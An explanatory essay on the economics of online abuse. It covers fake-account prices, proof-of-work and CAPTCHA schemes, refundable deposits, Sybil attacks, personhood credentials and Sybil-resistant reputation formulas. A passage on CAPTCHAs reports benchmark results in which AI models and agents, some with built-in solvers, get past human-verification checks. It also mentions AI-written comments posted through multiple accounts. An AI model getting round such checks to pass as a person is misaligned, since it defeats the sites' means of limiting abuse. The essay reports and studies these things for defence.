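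Software sellers tried switching to PayPal and Bitcoin without success. Pandey, Brunt and McCoy (2017), in *Undermining Cybercrime*, found something similar in the leaked customer database of vDOS, a service that knocked websites offline for a fee. After researchers and police disrupted its access to PayPal, vDOS moved to Bitcoin, but customers who had used ordinary payment methods were unlikely to follow. The data end in July 2016, and more people know how to use cryptocurrency now, so the same disruption might drive away fewer customers today.

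Paid reviews and votes may offer fewer openings of this kind. When a seller refunds a reviewer through PayPal, the transfer looks like an ordinary payment between two people, and shoppers pay for the product through Amazon.

### What a fake account costs

For many kinds of abuse, accounts are the main thing an attacker has to buy. Websites often try to limit these accounts by sending a code to a phone number at sign-up. In response, vendors keep large stocks of SIM cards and rent out each number just long enough to receive the code.

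The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which researchers at the University of Cambridge launched in December 2025, tracks what these vendors charge across more than 500 platforms. In the year to July 2025 the average price of one verification was:

| Country of the phone number | Average price |
|---|---|
| Russia | $0.08 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 |
| United States | $0.26 |
| Australia | $3.24 |
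| Japan | $4.93 |

The differences probably reflect what SIM cards cost and how strictly each country checks buyers' identities. If so, a telephone regulator can affect the price of abuse on a website it doesn't oversee. But an attacker can usually choose a number from a country where they cost less, unless the platform treats those numbers with more suspicion.

At these prices, a phone check does little to protect a valuable score. If Chatbot Arena required a phone number and allowed one vote per account, the thousand or so votes that could change its ranking would cost about $260 with American numbers. The accounts would also have to look genuine enough to avoid removal, and the index doesn't include that cost.

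Detection raises the price of a working fake account, because attackers also pay for accounts that soon stop working. In the early 2010s, researchers bought about 120,000 fake Twitter accounts from 27 merchants for around $5,000, or roughly 4 cents each. They learned to recognise the patterns each merchant used when registering accounts, and Twitter used their work to suspend accounts in bulk. Immediately afterwards, 90% of newly bought accounts were already suspended when they arrived, which raised the price of a working one to about 40 cents. Two weeks later, the share had fallen to 50% and the price to about 8 cents, because the merchants had found a partial way around the detector. Their listed prices had not changed.

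### How AI changes the sums

AI has done little to make ordinary spam more profitable, because writing was never a large part of the cost. A spammer writes an advertisement once and sends it to millions of people. Having a language model tailor each copy would make the campaign far more expensive. In the German university experiment, a personalised phishing email cost about $0.03. That is $30,000 per million emails, while Storm's pharmacy campaign earned less than $8 per million.

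The savings are much greater for attacks that used to require separate work for each victim. At the click rates in the same experiment, each click cost about 30 cents with AI-written messages and about $14.50 with messages that an expert had spent seven minutes on, if the expert's time is worth $30 an hour. Any victim whose click is worth more than 30 cents but less than $14.50 has become worth targeting individually. Both figures assume that messages reach the inbox, which the university had arranged. The gap is wide enough that other reasonable wages would lead to the same conclusion.

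Fixed costs may be falling too. *Failure got cheap*, by lucavauda, summarises an argument by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues (2025) about software flaws. When finding a flaw took an expert weeks, only programs with many users were worth attacking. If a language model can find one cheaply, thousands of little-used programs become worth attacking too. Small forums and shops may face the same change, since many have relied on being too small to bother with. *Offense at Scale*, by the security company Irregular, uses the term "attacker scarcity" for the old assumption that skilled attackers were too few to threaten many targets at once.

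Attackers and defenders have the same AI tools, but Irregular expects hackers to gain more from them, because a hacker can concentrate on the weakest point while a defender has to protect everything. It is also harder to measure how much AI saves a defender than how much it costs to send a phishing email. At curl, for example, AI tools found many real flaws, which should make the program safer, but they also gave the maintainers far more to check and fix.

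## Does charging for participation keep abusers out?

An operator can make abuse less profitable by charging for each message or post. At one cent per email, someone who sends 40 emails a day would pay 40 cents a day. A spammer would pay $10,000 per million messages, while the Storm botnet's pharmacy spam sold less than $8 worth of goods per million. Designers have also asked senders for computing time or a few seconds of human attention instead of money.

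### Puzzles for computers

*Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail* (Dwork and Naor, 1992) proposed that a sender's computer solve a puzzle for every message. The puzzle has to be moderately hard to solve but very easy to check. Solving a thousand puzzles also has to take about a thousand times as long as solving one, or bulk senders would do less work per message.

One puzzle that "Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail" proposes for email senders is to find a square root in arithmetic that wraps around at a prime number, as a clock wraps around at 12. If the prime is 23, a square root of 2 is 5, because 5 × 5 = 25, which wraps around to 2. The recipient can check the answer with one multiplication, but the sender needs roughly as many multiplications as the prime has binary digits to find it, so a prime with 1,024 binary digits gives the sender about a thousand times as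 much work.

The sender's program derives the puzzle from the message, the recipient's address and the time, so nobody can reuse a solution for another recipient. Friends and mailing lists could be exempt. Honest bulk senders, such as conference organisers, could pay a trusted agent who held a secret shortcut for solving the puzzles.

Back (2002), in *Hashcash*, describes a simpler scheme, first published in 1997 without knowledge of the earlier proposal. It uses a hash function, which turns any text into a random-looking string of ones and zeros. The sender's computer combines the recipient's address and the date with a number, and tries one number after another until the hash begins with k zeros:

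average number of tries = 2^k

For k = 20 that is about a million tries, and each extra zero doubles the work. The recipient's computer checks the result with a single hash and keeps a record of used solutions until they expire. In a related version, a server can raise k when it is busy and drop the puzzle when it is quiet.

Back acknowledged that this favours people with fast processors. Dwork, Goldberg and Naor tried to narrow the gap with puzzles that depend on memory speed, which varies less between machines. *On Memory-Bound Functions for Fighting Spam* reports that one such puzzle took only about four times as long on a television set-top box as on a workstation with 13 times the clock speed.

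### Why no puzzle was hard enough for spammers

Laurie and Clayton (2004), in *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work*, calculated how hard the puzzles would have to be. They assumed that spammers controlled a million infected computers and could use them to solve puzzles. People were sending about 25 billion legitimate emails a day, and the aim was to cut spam to 1% of that number. Each infected computer could then send no more than 250 messages a day:

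time per puzzle = 86,400 seconds in a day / 250 messages = 346 seconds

An honest user's computer sent an average of 60 emails a day, not counting mailing lists, so it would need nearly six hours a day to solve its puzzles. That is feasible, but no computer could send more than about four times the average.

Spammers who bought their own computers posed a similar problem. Laurie and Clayton estimated that keeping them from making a worthwhile profit would require puzzles that took about 43 seconds each, limiting a computer to 2,000 messages a day. Some honest people's machines would be four times slower, so they could send only about eight times the average number of messages per day.

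Real senders vary much more than that. In one day's records for about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider, fewer than 2% exceeded either daily limit. But many people switch on a computer shortly before sending their mail, while a spammer's machines can run all night. When Laurie and Clayton converted the daily limits to hourly ones, the stricter one affected 13% of honest senders and the looser one 5%.

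The 1% target was strict, since the best filters of the time let through spam equal to 6% of legitimate mail. A 6% target would cut the puzzle from 346 seconds to under a minute. But if spammers had six million infected computers, the puzzle would again need to take 346 seconds, so the conclusion doesn't depend much on the target.

Back responded that senders should have to do proof of work only when they first write to a stranger. In a mailing-list post titled *Proof-of-work analysis*, Laurie (2004) agreed that this might change the calculations but said it would add many complications.

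In *Proof of Work can Work*, Liu and Camp (2006) proposed that senders solve a computational puzzle for each email, with the difficulty depending on their reputation. Someone using a new address has to spend 350 seconds on each puzzle. After 14 emails without a spam report, the time drops to 10 seconds, but a single report raises it to 350 again for the next 14 emails. Liu and Camp simulated this system with a filter that they assumed caught 99% of spam and wrongly flagged 1% of honest mail. Spammers spent an average of 349 seconds per email, and honest senders spent 52.

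Most of the time honest senders spend on puzzles comes from false positives. If the filter wrongly flags 1% of their emails, about 13% fall within 14 messages of a mistake. If it wrongly flagged only one in a thousand, the average time would fall to about 15 seconds. But the puzzles become tolerable only with a very good filter, and a provider with such a filter has less need for puzzles.

Puzzles never became a standard part of email. The anti-spam specialist John Levine (2025), in *anti-spam WKBIs, Worsening google service reputation and abuse*, recalls that Microsoft tried a version in its mail systems for a while, and that all such schemes failed. Puzzles have returned on the web, where a free program called Anubis, released in 2025, makes a visitor's browser solve one before it shows a page. Many open-source projects use it to slow down programs that copy whole sites for AI companies.

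### Raising the price during an attack

Puzzles are one form of resource burning. *Resource Burning for Permissionless Systems* (Gupta, Saia and Young, 2020) applies this term to using up something scarce in a way that others can verify. In May 2020 Bitcoin, a digital currency that protects its records with puzzles like Hashcash's, was using electricity at a rate of about 58 terawatt-hours a year, comparable to Bangladesh's consumption.

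*Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* (2020) describes a common argument that resource burning can't be worthwhile. According to this argument, honest participants have to burn some fixed fraction of what the attacker burns, and more than the thing they are protecting is worth. They have to do this every time, because the attacker needs to succeed only once, so they soon burn more than they could have lost.

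Newer designs call the first step into question by charging more as demand rises. *Bankrupting DoS Attackers* (Chakraborty, Islam and colleagues, 2022) considers a server that an attacker is trying to overload with requests. The server divides time into windows, each just long enough for about one honest request to arrive. The first request in a window costs 1 unit, the second costs 2, and so on. An attacker who sends 100 requests in one window pays 1 + 2 + ... + 100 = 5,050 units.

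| Attacker's requests in one window | Attacker pays | An honest person who arrives next pays |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 100 | 5,050 | 101 |
| 1,000 | 500,500 | 1,001 |

Sending ten times as many requests costs the attacker about 100 times as much, but raises the honest person's price only tenfold. If the attacker spends B in total and there are g honest requests, the combined cost to the server and its honest users grows roughly in line with:

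√(B × g) + g

Chakraborty and colleagues prove that no pricing rule can do much better. A filter alone can't achieve this, because even if it blocks 99.9% of bad requests, the defender's costs still double when the attack doubles.

This advantage can remain even when the attacker uses stolen computers. Suppose each unit costs the attacker a hundredth of what it costs an honest person. The 100 requests then cost the attacker as much as about 50 units would cost an honest person, which is half of what the next honest person pays. But 1,000 requests cost the attacker as much as 5,005 units would cost an honest person, which is five times what the next honest person pays.

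The server has to estimate how many requests are legitimate, and a bad estimate makes the defence more expensive. People who arrive during an attack also face a price hundreds of times higher than usual. Some will leave, and driving them away may be the attacker's only goal.

Gupta, Saia and Young (2020), in *Bankrupting Sybil Despite Churn*, charge new accounts in the same way. An attacker could avoid the high charges by opening accounts slowly, so after enough turnover the system makes every member solve a small puzzle at the same time and removes those who fail. In simulations, honest members did up to 100 times less work than under earlier defences. The system wouldn't suit a review site, where honest members may be offline for months and miss the puzzle.

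For reviews, the same researchers suggest raising the price of posting while a filter is detecting many fakes, but they have only a preliminary analysis of how well this would work. The stronger results for servers and accounts come from proofs and simulations, so they don't show how real users would react to changing prices.

### Puzzles for people

Websites use CAPTCHAs, tests such as picking out the photographs that contain a bus, to tell people from programs. *Explaining CAPTCHA* (Rijo, 2026) describes the original idea as economic, in that the task should take a person little effort but require a lot of resources to complete with software.

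But attackers can pay people to solve CAPTCHAs. Solving services send the puzzles to workers in low-wage countries, who return the answers within seconds. *Re: CAPTCHAs* (Motoyama et al., 2010) found that the price of a thousand solutions fell from nearly $10 in 2007 to $1 in 2009.

At that price, a CAPTCHA costs an attacker a tenth of a cent. An honest visitor who spends ten seconds on one loses time worth about 5.6 cents at $20 an hour, more than 50 times as much. Gupta and colleagues' survey of resource burning cites an estimate that people spent 150,000 hours a day on CAPTCHAs in 2012.

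A charge of even a tenth of a cent per message would have made the Storm spam campaign unprofitable. But websites usually ask for a CAPTCHA only at sign-up. If each CAPTCHA costs a tenth of a cent to solve, a spammer who sends 1,000 emails from each account pays $1 per million emails.

Software can now solve many CAPTCHAs. *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs* (2023) compared people's results with published results for bots and found that bots could be faster and more accurate. People solved image puzzles correctly between 71% and 82% of the time. In *Breaking reCAPTCHAv2* (2024), a bot needed about as many attempts as a person to get past Google's image puzzles.

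General-purpose AI agents were slower to catch up. On *Open CaptchaWorld* (2025), a test with 20 types of puzzle, people solved 93.3% and the best agent solved around 40%, according to *CaptchaMind* (2026). A year later, *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested eight AI models on ten other types. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90% and GPT-5.4 70%. Scores fell when the pages were cluttered, and again when a correct answer counted only if the clicks and mouse movements leading to it also looked valid. Companies have released stronger models since.

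Some CAPTCHAs still stop some AI agents. *Broken Gates* (2026) found that agents with built-in CAPTCHA solvers got past two widely used systems, while agents without them often recognised the puzzle but failed it. In *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier describes an advanced Claude model that spent so long looking for an odd shape that the test expired.

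Such gaps may not last, because developers can train models on the puzzles. In *CAPTCHA Solving for Native GUI Agents* (2026), training raised one open model's success rate from 39.3% to 84.2%. New designs can also be hard for people. *GestaltBench* (2026) tested puzzles with hidden pictures. On one type, people succeeded 69% of the time and AI models 47%, so the puzzle would turn away nearly a third of honest visitors at the first attempt. On another type, the best model beat people by 17 percentage points.

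A program can be useful to an attacker without solving puzzles as well as people do, since one that succeeds 40% of the time needs only two or three attempts on average. Even if no program could solve a puzzle, an attacker could pay a person to do it.

Many sites now show a puzzle only to visitors who look suspicious. Google's reCAPTCHA v3 scores each visitor's behaviour, and the site decides how to use the score. Cloudflare's Turnstile runs checks in the browser, including small computing puzzles, and usually asks the visitor to do no more than tick a box. These systems rely more on detecting bots than on making them do work.

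### Fees and refundable deposits

Money is harder to steal unnoticed than computing time. An infected computer can solve puzzles without its owner noticing, but most people would eventually notice money leaving their account. But a flat fee would be expensive for honest senders. In their conference slides, Laurie and Clayton put the cost of a one-cent charge per email at $91 billion a year.

Thede Loder, Marshall Van Alstyne and Rick Wash proposed a refundable deposit instead, in *An Economic Answer to Unsolicited Communication* (2004). A stranger who wants to email someone first puts up an "attention bond" of a size the recipient has chosen. After reading the message, the recipient either returns the bond or keeps it. People already in the recipient's contacts pay nothing.

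Suppose the bond is 5 cents, and recipients keep it for 80% of a spammer's messages but only 5% of an honest stranger's:

| | Spammer | Honest stranger |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | 1,000,000 | 20 |
| Total deposits | $50,000 | $1 |
| Deposits that recipients keep | $40,000 | 5 cents |

A flat 5-cent fee would charge the spammer and the honest stranger the same amount per message, but with the bond the spammer pays 4 cents per message and the stranger a quarter of a cent. Senders can often predict better than any filter whether their message will be welcome, and the bond makes use of this. Loder and colleagues showed that in some cases recipients would be better off with bonds than with a free filter that never made mistakes, because a message the filter would have blocked might come with enough money to make reading it worthwhile.

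The scheme relies on recipients to judge messages fairly, even though they gain by keeping every bond. A dishonest recipient could open thousands of email addresses to collect bonds from strangers. Honest senders can limit their losses by writing only to people they trust, but then the bond discourages the contact it was meant to allow. Processing a 5-cent payment can also cost more than 5 cents.

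The email security company IronPort ran a version for bulk mailers called Bonded Sender, in which a mailer lost part of its deposit if too many recipients complained. This avoids some of these problems because it needs fewer payments and no single recipient decides whether the mailer loses money.

Some submission queues also charge. Since June 2017 Valve, which runs the online games shop Steam, has charged developers $100 for each game and returned the money once the game has earned $1,000. Valve had considered fees of up to $5,000, but chose the lowest figure after hearing from developers. More than 18,000 new games appeared on Steam in 2024, far more than in 2017. The fee replaced a system in which users voted on which games to admit, so it may have deterred some developers even though the total rose. But $100 was too little to keep the queue short.

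IJCAI, a major AI conference, set a $100 fee per paper for 2026, with the proceeds going to support its reviewers. It waived the fee for any paper whose authors had no other submission, so the charge falls on those who add most to the reviewers' work.

### Who pays, and who gives up

A common objection is that a uniform price is hardest on poor people and volunteers, while a rich attacker can easily afford it. A $100 fee might be a few hours' pay for a programmer in California and more than a week's pay for someone in a poor country. Memory-bound puzzles reduce the advantage of owning a fast computer, but they don't help volunteers who send a lot of legitimate mail.

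Volunteers also tend to gain little from each contribution. Someone who corrects a spelling mistake on Wikipedia earns nothing, so even a small charge may put them off. An advertiser who adds a link to the same page may expect to make money from it. In such cases a fee can make things worse by driving away more honest contributors than attackers.

Charging for reviews would create the same problem. The Amazon seller in the earlier example paid $19.37 for a fake review and needed 2.4 extra sales to break even. If Amazon charged $1 to post a review, the seller would need about 2.5. Honest customers would also have to pay the dollar, and many would stop writing reviews because they get nothing for them.

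The objection is weaker for bulk spam, where even a rich attacker has no reason to pay more than a message earns. But prices don't stop the most profitable campaigns. Laurie and Clayton estimated that about 3 in 100,000 spam messages led to a sale. At that rate, an advertiser could pay a tenth of a cent per message and still make money on any sale that brought in more than $33 in profit, such as a $50 mortgage lead.

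Refunds and free allowances can spare most honest people the charge. IJCAI can offer free submissions because authors put their names on their papers and have reputations to protect. But if a forum gave every new account ten free posts, an attacker with a thousand accounts would get ten thousand.

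## How can a system cope when one person can be a thousand accounts?

Free allowances, one vote per member and lifetime bans all depend on each account belonging to a different person. An operator can rely on someone to check this, or let people open unlimited accounts and try to make the extra ones useless.

### Why a system can't rule out fake accounts by itself

In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), Douceur asked whether a computer can tell how many separate participants it is dealing with when no authority vouches for them. The paper assumes favourable conditions, in which every message arrives, nobody can jam the network, and participants can sign messages with keys that others can't forge. A key shows that two messages came from the same account, but one person can create a million keys.

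If no authority vouches for strangers, the computer can test them itself. Two accounts can prove that they are separate only by doing something together that one participant couldn't do alone. The computer might therefore send each account a puzzle at the same time, hard enough to keep an ordinary machine busy for the whole time allowed.

An attacker with 50 times the computing power of the weakest honest participant can solve 50 puzzles in the time allowed for one, and so pass for 50 participants. A harder puzzle doesn't help, because the weakest honest participant would then fail. The computer checking the accounts also has to test them all at the same moment. Otherwise the attacker can use the same machine to solve the puzzles one after another and build up any number of accounts.

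The computer could instead accept anyone for whom enough existing members vouch. Suppose it requires ten. An attacker who gets ten accounts accepted can use them to vouch for an unlimited number of others. Even an attacker who can pass only one test at a time can exploit members who test newcomers at different times:

fake accounts accepted = honest members / vouchers required

The attacker can divide 1,000 honest members into 100 groups of ten and present a different identity to each group in turn. Each identity then has the ten members it needs to vouch for it, so the computer accepts all 100 identities.

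Douceur concludes that a large system without an authority can prevent one person from running many accounts only under unrealistic conditions, such as when participants have nearly equal resources and are all tested at the same time. Requiring each account to solve a puzzle still limits how many accounts an attacker with limited resources can create, but the limit may be too high. If a system works only while fewer than 30% of its accounts are dishonest, and each attacker can run 50 accounts, it fails when about 1% of its participants are attackers.

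Some systems implicitly depend on an authority. A site that allows one account per internet address relies on the organisations that hand out addresses, and can lose that protection if they change how they do so. A site that checks phone numbers relies on telephone companies in the same way.

According to *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, only a trusted authority could eliminate fake accounts completely. But the survey notes that Douceur gives no method for ensuring that each person gets only one identity. In practice, somebody usually has to check people in person, and the authority has to cancel lost or stolen identities.

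### What free names cost newcomers

A site that can't tell which accounts belong to the same person can still record how each account behaves and warn users about the ones that behave badly. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (1999), Friedman and Resnick worked out how much cooperation this can achieve when anyone can open a new account for free.

In their model, players meet in random pairs, and each decides whether to cooperate or cheat. If both cooperate, each gains 1. If one cheats a cooperating partner, the cheater gains 2 and the partner loses 1. If both cheat, neither gains anything. After each round, a fraction α of the players leave and newcomers replace them. Anyone can look up what a name has done before.

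When names are permanent, players can keep cooperation going by cheating only those who broke the rules in the previous round. This stops working if players can freely change names, because a player can cheat, collect a payoff of 2, and return as a newcomer with a clean record.

In a group that never made mistakes, the players could deter cheating by threatening to stop cooperating altogether as soon as anyone cheated. But in a large group somebody will press the wrong key or lose a connection in almost every round, and one vandal could end cooperation for everyone.

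A more robust solution makes newcomers pay dues. Established players cheat newcomers some of the time, and newcomers have to cooperate anyway. This makes an old name worth keeping. Let q be how often an established player cheats a newcomer. In a large group with few mistakes, the dues are just high enough to deter cheating when:

(1 − α) × (2 − α) × q = 1

The 1 on the right is the extra gain from cheating a partner once. The left side is the expected loss from starting again. A player has a 1 − α chance of still being in the game next round, and a newcomer can expect (2 − α) × q less in that round than an established player. If 10% of players leave each round, q has to be about 58%. The average payoff per round falls from 1 to:

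1 − α / (2 − α)

That is about 0.95 when α is 10%, and 0.89 when it is 20%. Friedman and Resnick proved that no other stable arrangement does noticeably better in a large group where people occasionally make mistakes. Any such arrangement has to make an old name worth more than a new one, and dues are the least wasteful way to do it. When an established player cheats a newcomer, the newcomer loses 2 and the established player gains 1, compared with what they would get if both cooperated. If both cheated, each would lose 1.

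The model's 5% loss assumes that newcomers stay and pay. On Wikipedia, many people left after their first edits were rejected, so the real loss can be higher.

A newcomer's dues can be a delay, a risk or a demand for proof. On eBay in the 1990s, a seller might wait for a newcomer's cheque to clear before sending the goods, but send them to an established buyer at once. When people traded cards for the game Magic by post, they expected the less established trader to send theirs first. An online support group of about 400 parents of premature babies discovered that someone had been deceiving them for months. Many stopped posting, and the group began checking that members really had premature babies, which put off some newcomers.

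Entry fees could replace these dues, but a fee high enough to deter rich cheats may exclude poor honest people. Friedman and Resnick therefore proposed a free name that its owner can't replace. An intermediary gives each person one such name for a particular group of sites. People don't have to use it, but others will distrust anyone who doesn't.

The intermediary needs to know who has already received a name, but not which name. The paper compares the solution to a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper. Ann writes her chosen name on a letter, seals it inside the envelope and signs the outside. The intermediary checks that she hasn't applied before, then signs the envelope without opening it. The carbon paper copies the intermediary's signature onto the letter, which Ann takes out and uses as proof.

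Computers can do the same with a *blind signature*. Here is an example with small numbers, using arithmetic that wraps around at 33. The intermediary signs a number by raising it to a secret power, 7. Anyone can check the signature by raising it to the 3rd power, which should give back the original number.

1. Ann's new name is the number 5. She picks a random number, 2, and multiplies 5 by 2³. The result is 40, which wraps around to 7.
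2. The intermediary receives 7 and signs it. The 7th power of 7 wraps around to 28.
3. Ann divides 28 by her random number and gets 14.
4. A website checks the signature. The 3rd power of 14 wraps around to 5, so the signature is valid for Ann's name.

The intermediary has seen 7 and 28, but never 5 or 14. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long, so that nobody can work out the secret power. Ann should also wait before using her name, or the intermediary could guess that the newest name belongs to the latest applicant.

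The operator still has to decide how many sites one name should cover. If it covers every support group, someone banned from one group can't move on to the next. But using a single name everywhere creates a detailed record of its owner's activity, which could reveal who they are. And the scheme fails if an attacker can borrow other people's identities to apply for more names.

### Proof of personhood

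*Personhood credentials* (2024) revives this idea as a response to AI. A personhood credential shows that its holder is a real person without revealing which person. It relies on AI being unable to pass as a human being in the physical world or break modern cryptography. For example, an AI program can't show a passport at an office, though it may be able to solve a CAPTCHA or fake a selfie.

In one common design, it works like this:

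1. An issuer checks that the applicant is a person who doesn't already have a credential.
2. The applicant's phone creates a secret number. The issuer adds a scrambled version of it to a public list, but never sees the number itself.
3. When the person joins a site, the phone combines the secret number with the site's name to produce a code. The same person always gets the same code at that site, so the site can refuse a second account.
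4. The phone also sends a *zero-knowledge proof*, which shows that the code came from a secret number on the list without revealing which one.

The same person has a different code at every site, so two sites can't compare codes to find out that they share a user. The issuer can't trace where people use their credentials either. A site can limit each person to ten posts a day or one vote, and a ban on the code is hard to escape.

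Governments could issue credentials to everyone with a tax number, or build them on digital driving licences. *Personhood credentials* favours no particular method, but recommends several issuers so that people can choose one they trust. This weakens the rule of one account per person, because someone with credentials from five issuers could open five accounts, though five are much easier to cope with than a thousand.

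A system can also check people without documents. In 2008 the computer scientists Bryan Ford and Jacob Strauss proposed "pseudonym parties". Everyone who wants a credential goes to one of many gatherings held at the same time. The organisers close the doors, then give each person one token on the way out. Nobody can attend two gatherings at once, so nobody gets two tokens. This meets Douceur's requirement for simultaneous tests, and everyone has equal resources because everyone has one body. But people who are ill, at work or far from a gathering miss out, and a dishonest organiser can hand extra tokens to friends.

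The largest private scheme is World, formerly Worldcoin, which Sam Altman of OpenAI co-founded. A metal sphere called an Orb photographs a person's irises and turns the pattern into a code. World's system compares the code with those of everyone already signed up and rejects a match.

This comparison has to be extremely accurate. Suppose it wrongly matches two different people once in a billion comparisons. With 12 million existing members, a newcomer has a 1.2% chance of being mistaken for one of them. With a billion members, the chance is 63%. That is one reason to use irises, which distinguish people better than faces do.

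World had verified about 12 million people by May 2025, less than 0.2% of the world's population. A website that accepted only World's members would turn away most of its visitors, even if the membership were several times larger.

World has also had trouble with regulators in several countries. Kenya suspended its sign-ups in August 2023, and in May 2025 a Kenyan court ordered it to delete the biometric data it had collected there. Spain's data protection agency ordered it to stop scanning people in March 2024. In December 2024 the Bavarian authority, which supervises World in the European Union, ordered it to improve how it lets people delete their data, and World appealed.

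In January 2025 Brazil's regulator barred World from paying people in cryptocurrency for their scans, because the payment might keep them from consenting freely. That concern is greatest for the people who need the money most, who are also the most likely to accept money for the credential itself.

### What a credential doesn't prove

A credential shows that a person registered, but somebody else may be using it. In May 2023, news reports described sellers offering World accounts to buyers in China for $30 or less, after people in poorer countries had agreed to have their eyes scanned. Idena, a cryptocurrency network, had its members solve puzzles at the same time to show that each was a separate person. A 2024 study by Puja Ohlhaver and colleagues found that a small number of operators had gained control of many Idena accounts, partly by paying people to solve the puzzles.

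Even so, a credential can make an attack much more expensive. At $30 each, the thousand or so votes that could change the ranking on Chatbot Arena would cost $30,000, compared with about $260 using American phone numbers. The attacker would also need a thousand willing people, and a site could ban each of them permanently, though a ban may not deter someone who has never wanted to use the site.

An issuer can also abuse its position. A government could issue a million credentials for citizens who don't exist, and privacy protections would make this harder for outsiders to notice. It could also refuse credentials to its critics. *Personhood credentials* lists checks on issuers' power among the areas that need careful management, along with equal access, free expression, and resistance to attacks and errors. If many sites required a credential, people without documents, a smartphone or a nearby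 office would be the first to lose access.

The paper's argument for accepting these risks is that the alternative may be worse. If deception by AI gets out of control, institutions may start demanding people's legal identities and linking them to everything they do online. That possibility is a good reason to prefer anonymous credentials to ordinary identity checks, but a weaker reason to require credentials on sites that manage without either.

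AI agents, which act online for their users, complicate what a credential means. If Ann lets an agent post through her account, her credential shows that a person is responsible for the posts, even though a machine wrote them. Limits on the number of posts would still apply. If Reddit had required credentials, the Zurich researchers would have needed a real person for each of their dozens of accounts, but those people could have posted AI-written comments. A forum that wants only human writing would need another rule.

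### Why a system can't treat all accounts alike

Operators who don't want to depend on an issuer can look at the links between accounts, such as friendships, ratings or endorsements. Anyone can open a thousand accounts, but getting strangers to trust them is harder. The aim is a *sybilproof* score, which nobody can improve by creating extra accounts.

Alice Cheng and Eric Friedman proved in 2005 that this is impossible if the formula treats all accounts alike. They called such a formula symmetric, meaning that it uses only the pattern of links, so two accounts that swapped all their links would also swap scores.

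Suppose a network has 1,000 accounts. Ann has the highest score, and an attacker called Mal is in 400th place. Mal creates 1,000 fake accounts and links them to one another exactly as the real ones are linked, so every real account has a fake twin. The original network and the copy have the same pattern of links, so a symmetric formula has to give Ann and her twin the same score. Mal now controls an account that ties for first place, although no honest person has ever trusted it.

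This argument applies to every symmetric formula except those that give everyone the same score, which are useless. A program can do the work of copying a whole network. *Network Economics* (Loiseau, 2016) gives a stronger version of the theorem in which the attacker adds only one account.

PageRank, the formula behind Google's original search engine, shows how large the gain can be. It models a person moving from page to page at random, who at each step follows a link with probability c, usually 85%, and otherwise jumps to a new starting page. A page's score is the share of time the person spends there. The same method can score accounts by treating each endorsement as a link.

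If the jumps can land on any account, every fake account brings in visits. Suppose there are 1,000 honest accounts and Mal adds 1,000 fakes. About half of all jumps now land on a fake. If every fake links only to Mal's main account, and that account links only to the fakes, the visitor can't leave until the next jump. Mal's main account then gets this share of all visits:

½ × c / (1 + c) = 23%

An average honest account gets no more than 0.05%, and Mal has achieved this without a single link from an honest person.

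### Starting from trusted accounts

To get around the theorem, the operator has to stop treating accounts alike. It picks some accounts to trust from the start, called *seeds*, and calculates everyone else's score from them. Ann and her twin can then have different scores, because Ann may have links from a seed and her twin has none.

EigenTrust, a 2003 design for file-sharing networks, does this by letting PageRank's jumps land only on seeds. It also gives more weight to links between users who have had more satisfactory dealings. A group of fake accounts gets no visits unless an honest account links to one of them.

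But once the visitor reaches Mal's account, Mal can still use fakes to keep them there. If Mal links to a fake that links straight back, the visitor returns to Mal's account every second step until the next jump. The average number of visits for each arrival from outside is:

1 + c² + c⁴ + ... = 1 / (1 − c²)

With c at 85%, that is 3.6 visits, compared with one if the visitor never came back. Extra fakes can't raise it above 3.6, so seeds limit the gain but don't eliminate it. *Resisting Sybils in Peer-to-peer Markets* (Traupman, 2007) found in simulations that 50 fakes more than doubled an attacker's EigenTrust score. Extra fakes help when the attacker also has links to honest accounts, because each fake makes the visitor less likely to follow one of those links.

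Seeds also become a target. Fake accounts created by a dishonest seed had, on average, nine times the reputation of those created by an ordinary user. The seed could use these accounts to cheat people and then abandon the accounts, while its own score fell by only about 5%.

Traupman also found that EigenTrust scores grow with the number of good transactions and largely ignore bad ones, so a busy cheat can outscore an honest newcomer even without fake accounts. Traupman's alternative compares each user with the highest-scoring user who has the same amount of feedback. In the simulations, fake accounts no longer raised the score of an attacker who wasn't a seed.

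SybilRank, which Qiang Cao and colleagues published in 2012, looks for fake accounts on social networks. It uses random walks that stop early, according to Ultipa's software manual *SybilRank*. The seed accounts start with all the trust, and at each step every account divides its trust equally among its friends. After about 20 steps in a network of a million people, trust has spread through most of the honest accounts, but little has reached the fakes if only a few friendships connect the two groups. If the walks ran much longer, the fakes would end up with as much trust per friendship as anyone else.

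SybilRank then divides each account's trust by its number of friends, so that popular people don't have an advantage, and puts the accounts with the lowest scores at the top of a list for staff to inspect.

### Counting the people fooled instead of the fakes

Advogato, a website for free-software developers that the programmer Raph Levien launched in 1999, used a method with a stricter limit. Members certified one another, and the site decided whom to accept by treating trust like water flowing through pipes from the seed. Each account had a capacity, the most trust that could flow into it, and accounts farther from the seed had smaller capacities. An account needed one unit of trust to be accepted and could pass on the rest to people it had certified.

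Here is a small example:

| Account | Capacity | Units it can pass on |
|---|---|---|
| The seed | 13 | 12 |
| Ann, Bob and Cal, certified by the seed | 4 each | 3 each |
| Accounts certified by Ann, Bob or Cal | 3 each | 2 each |
| Accounts one step further away | 1 each | 0 |

Ann and Bob each certify three honest people. Cal certifies one honest person, Dee, but is also tricked into certifying Mal, who certifies 1,000 fakes. The site then finds the *maximum flow*, the largest number of units that can reach accounts without exceeding any capacity.

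The seed keeps one unit and sends four each to Ann, Bob and Cal, who each keep one and pass on three. That is enough for everyone Ann and Bob certified to get in. Dee, Mal and the 1,000 fakes have to share Cal's three, because Cal is their only connection to the seed. At most three of Mal's accounts get in, even if there were a million of them.

In general:

dishonest accounts accepted ≤ total of (capacity − 1) over all the honest accounts that were fooled

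If Mal tricks Ann as well, the limit rises from three to six. Creating more fakes doesn't raise it, because each accepted fake uses up a unit that had to come through somebody Mal fooled. The limit depends heavily on whom Mal fools. On the real site, accounts next to the seed could have a capacity of 200, so fooling one of them could let in 199 fakes, while fooling someone with a capacity of 2 let in only one.

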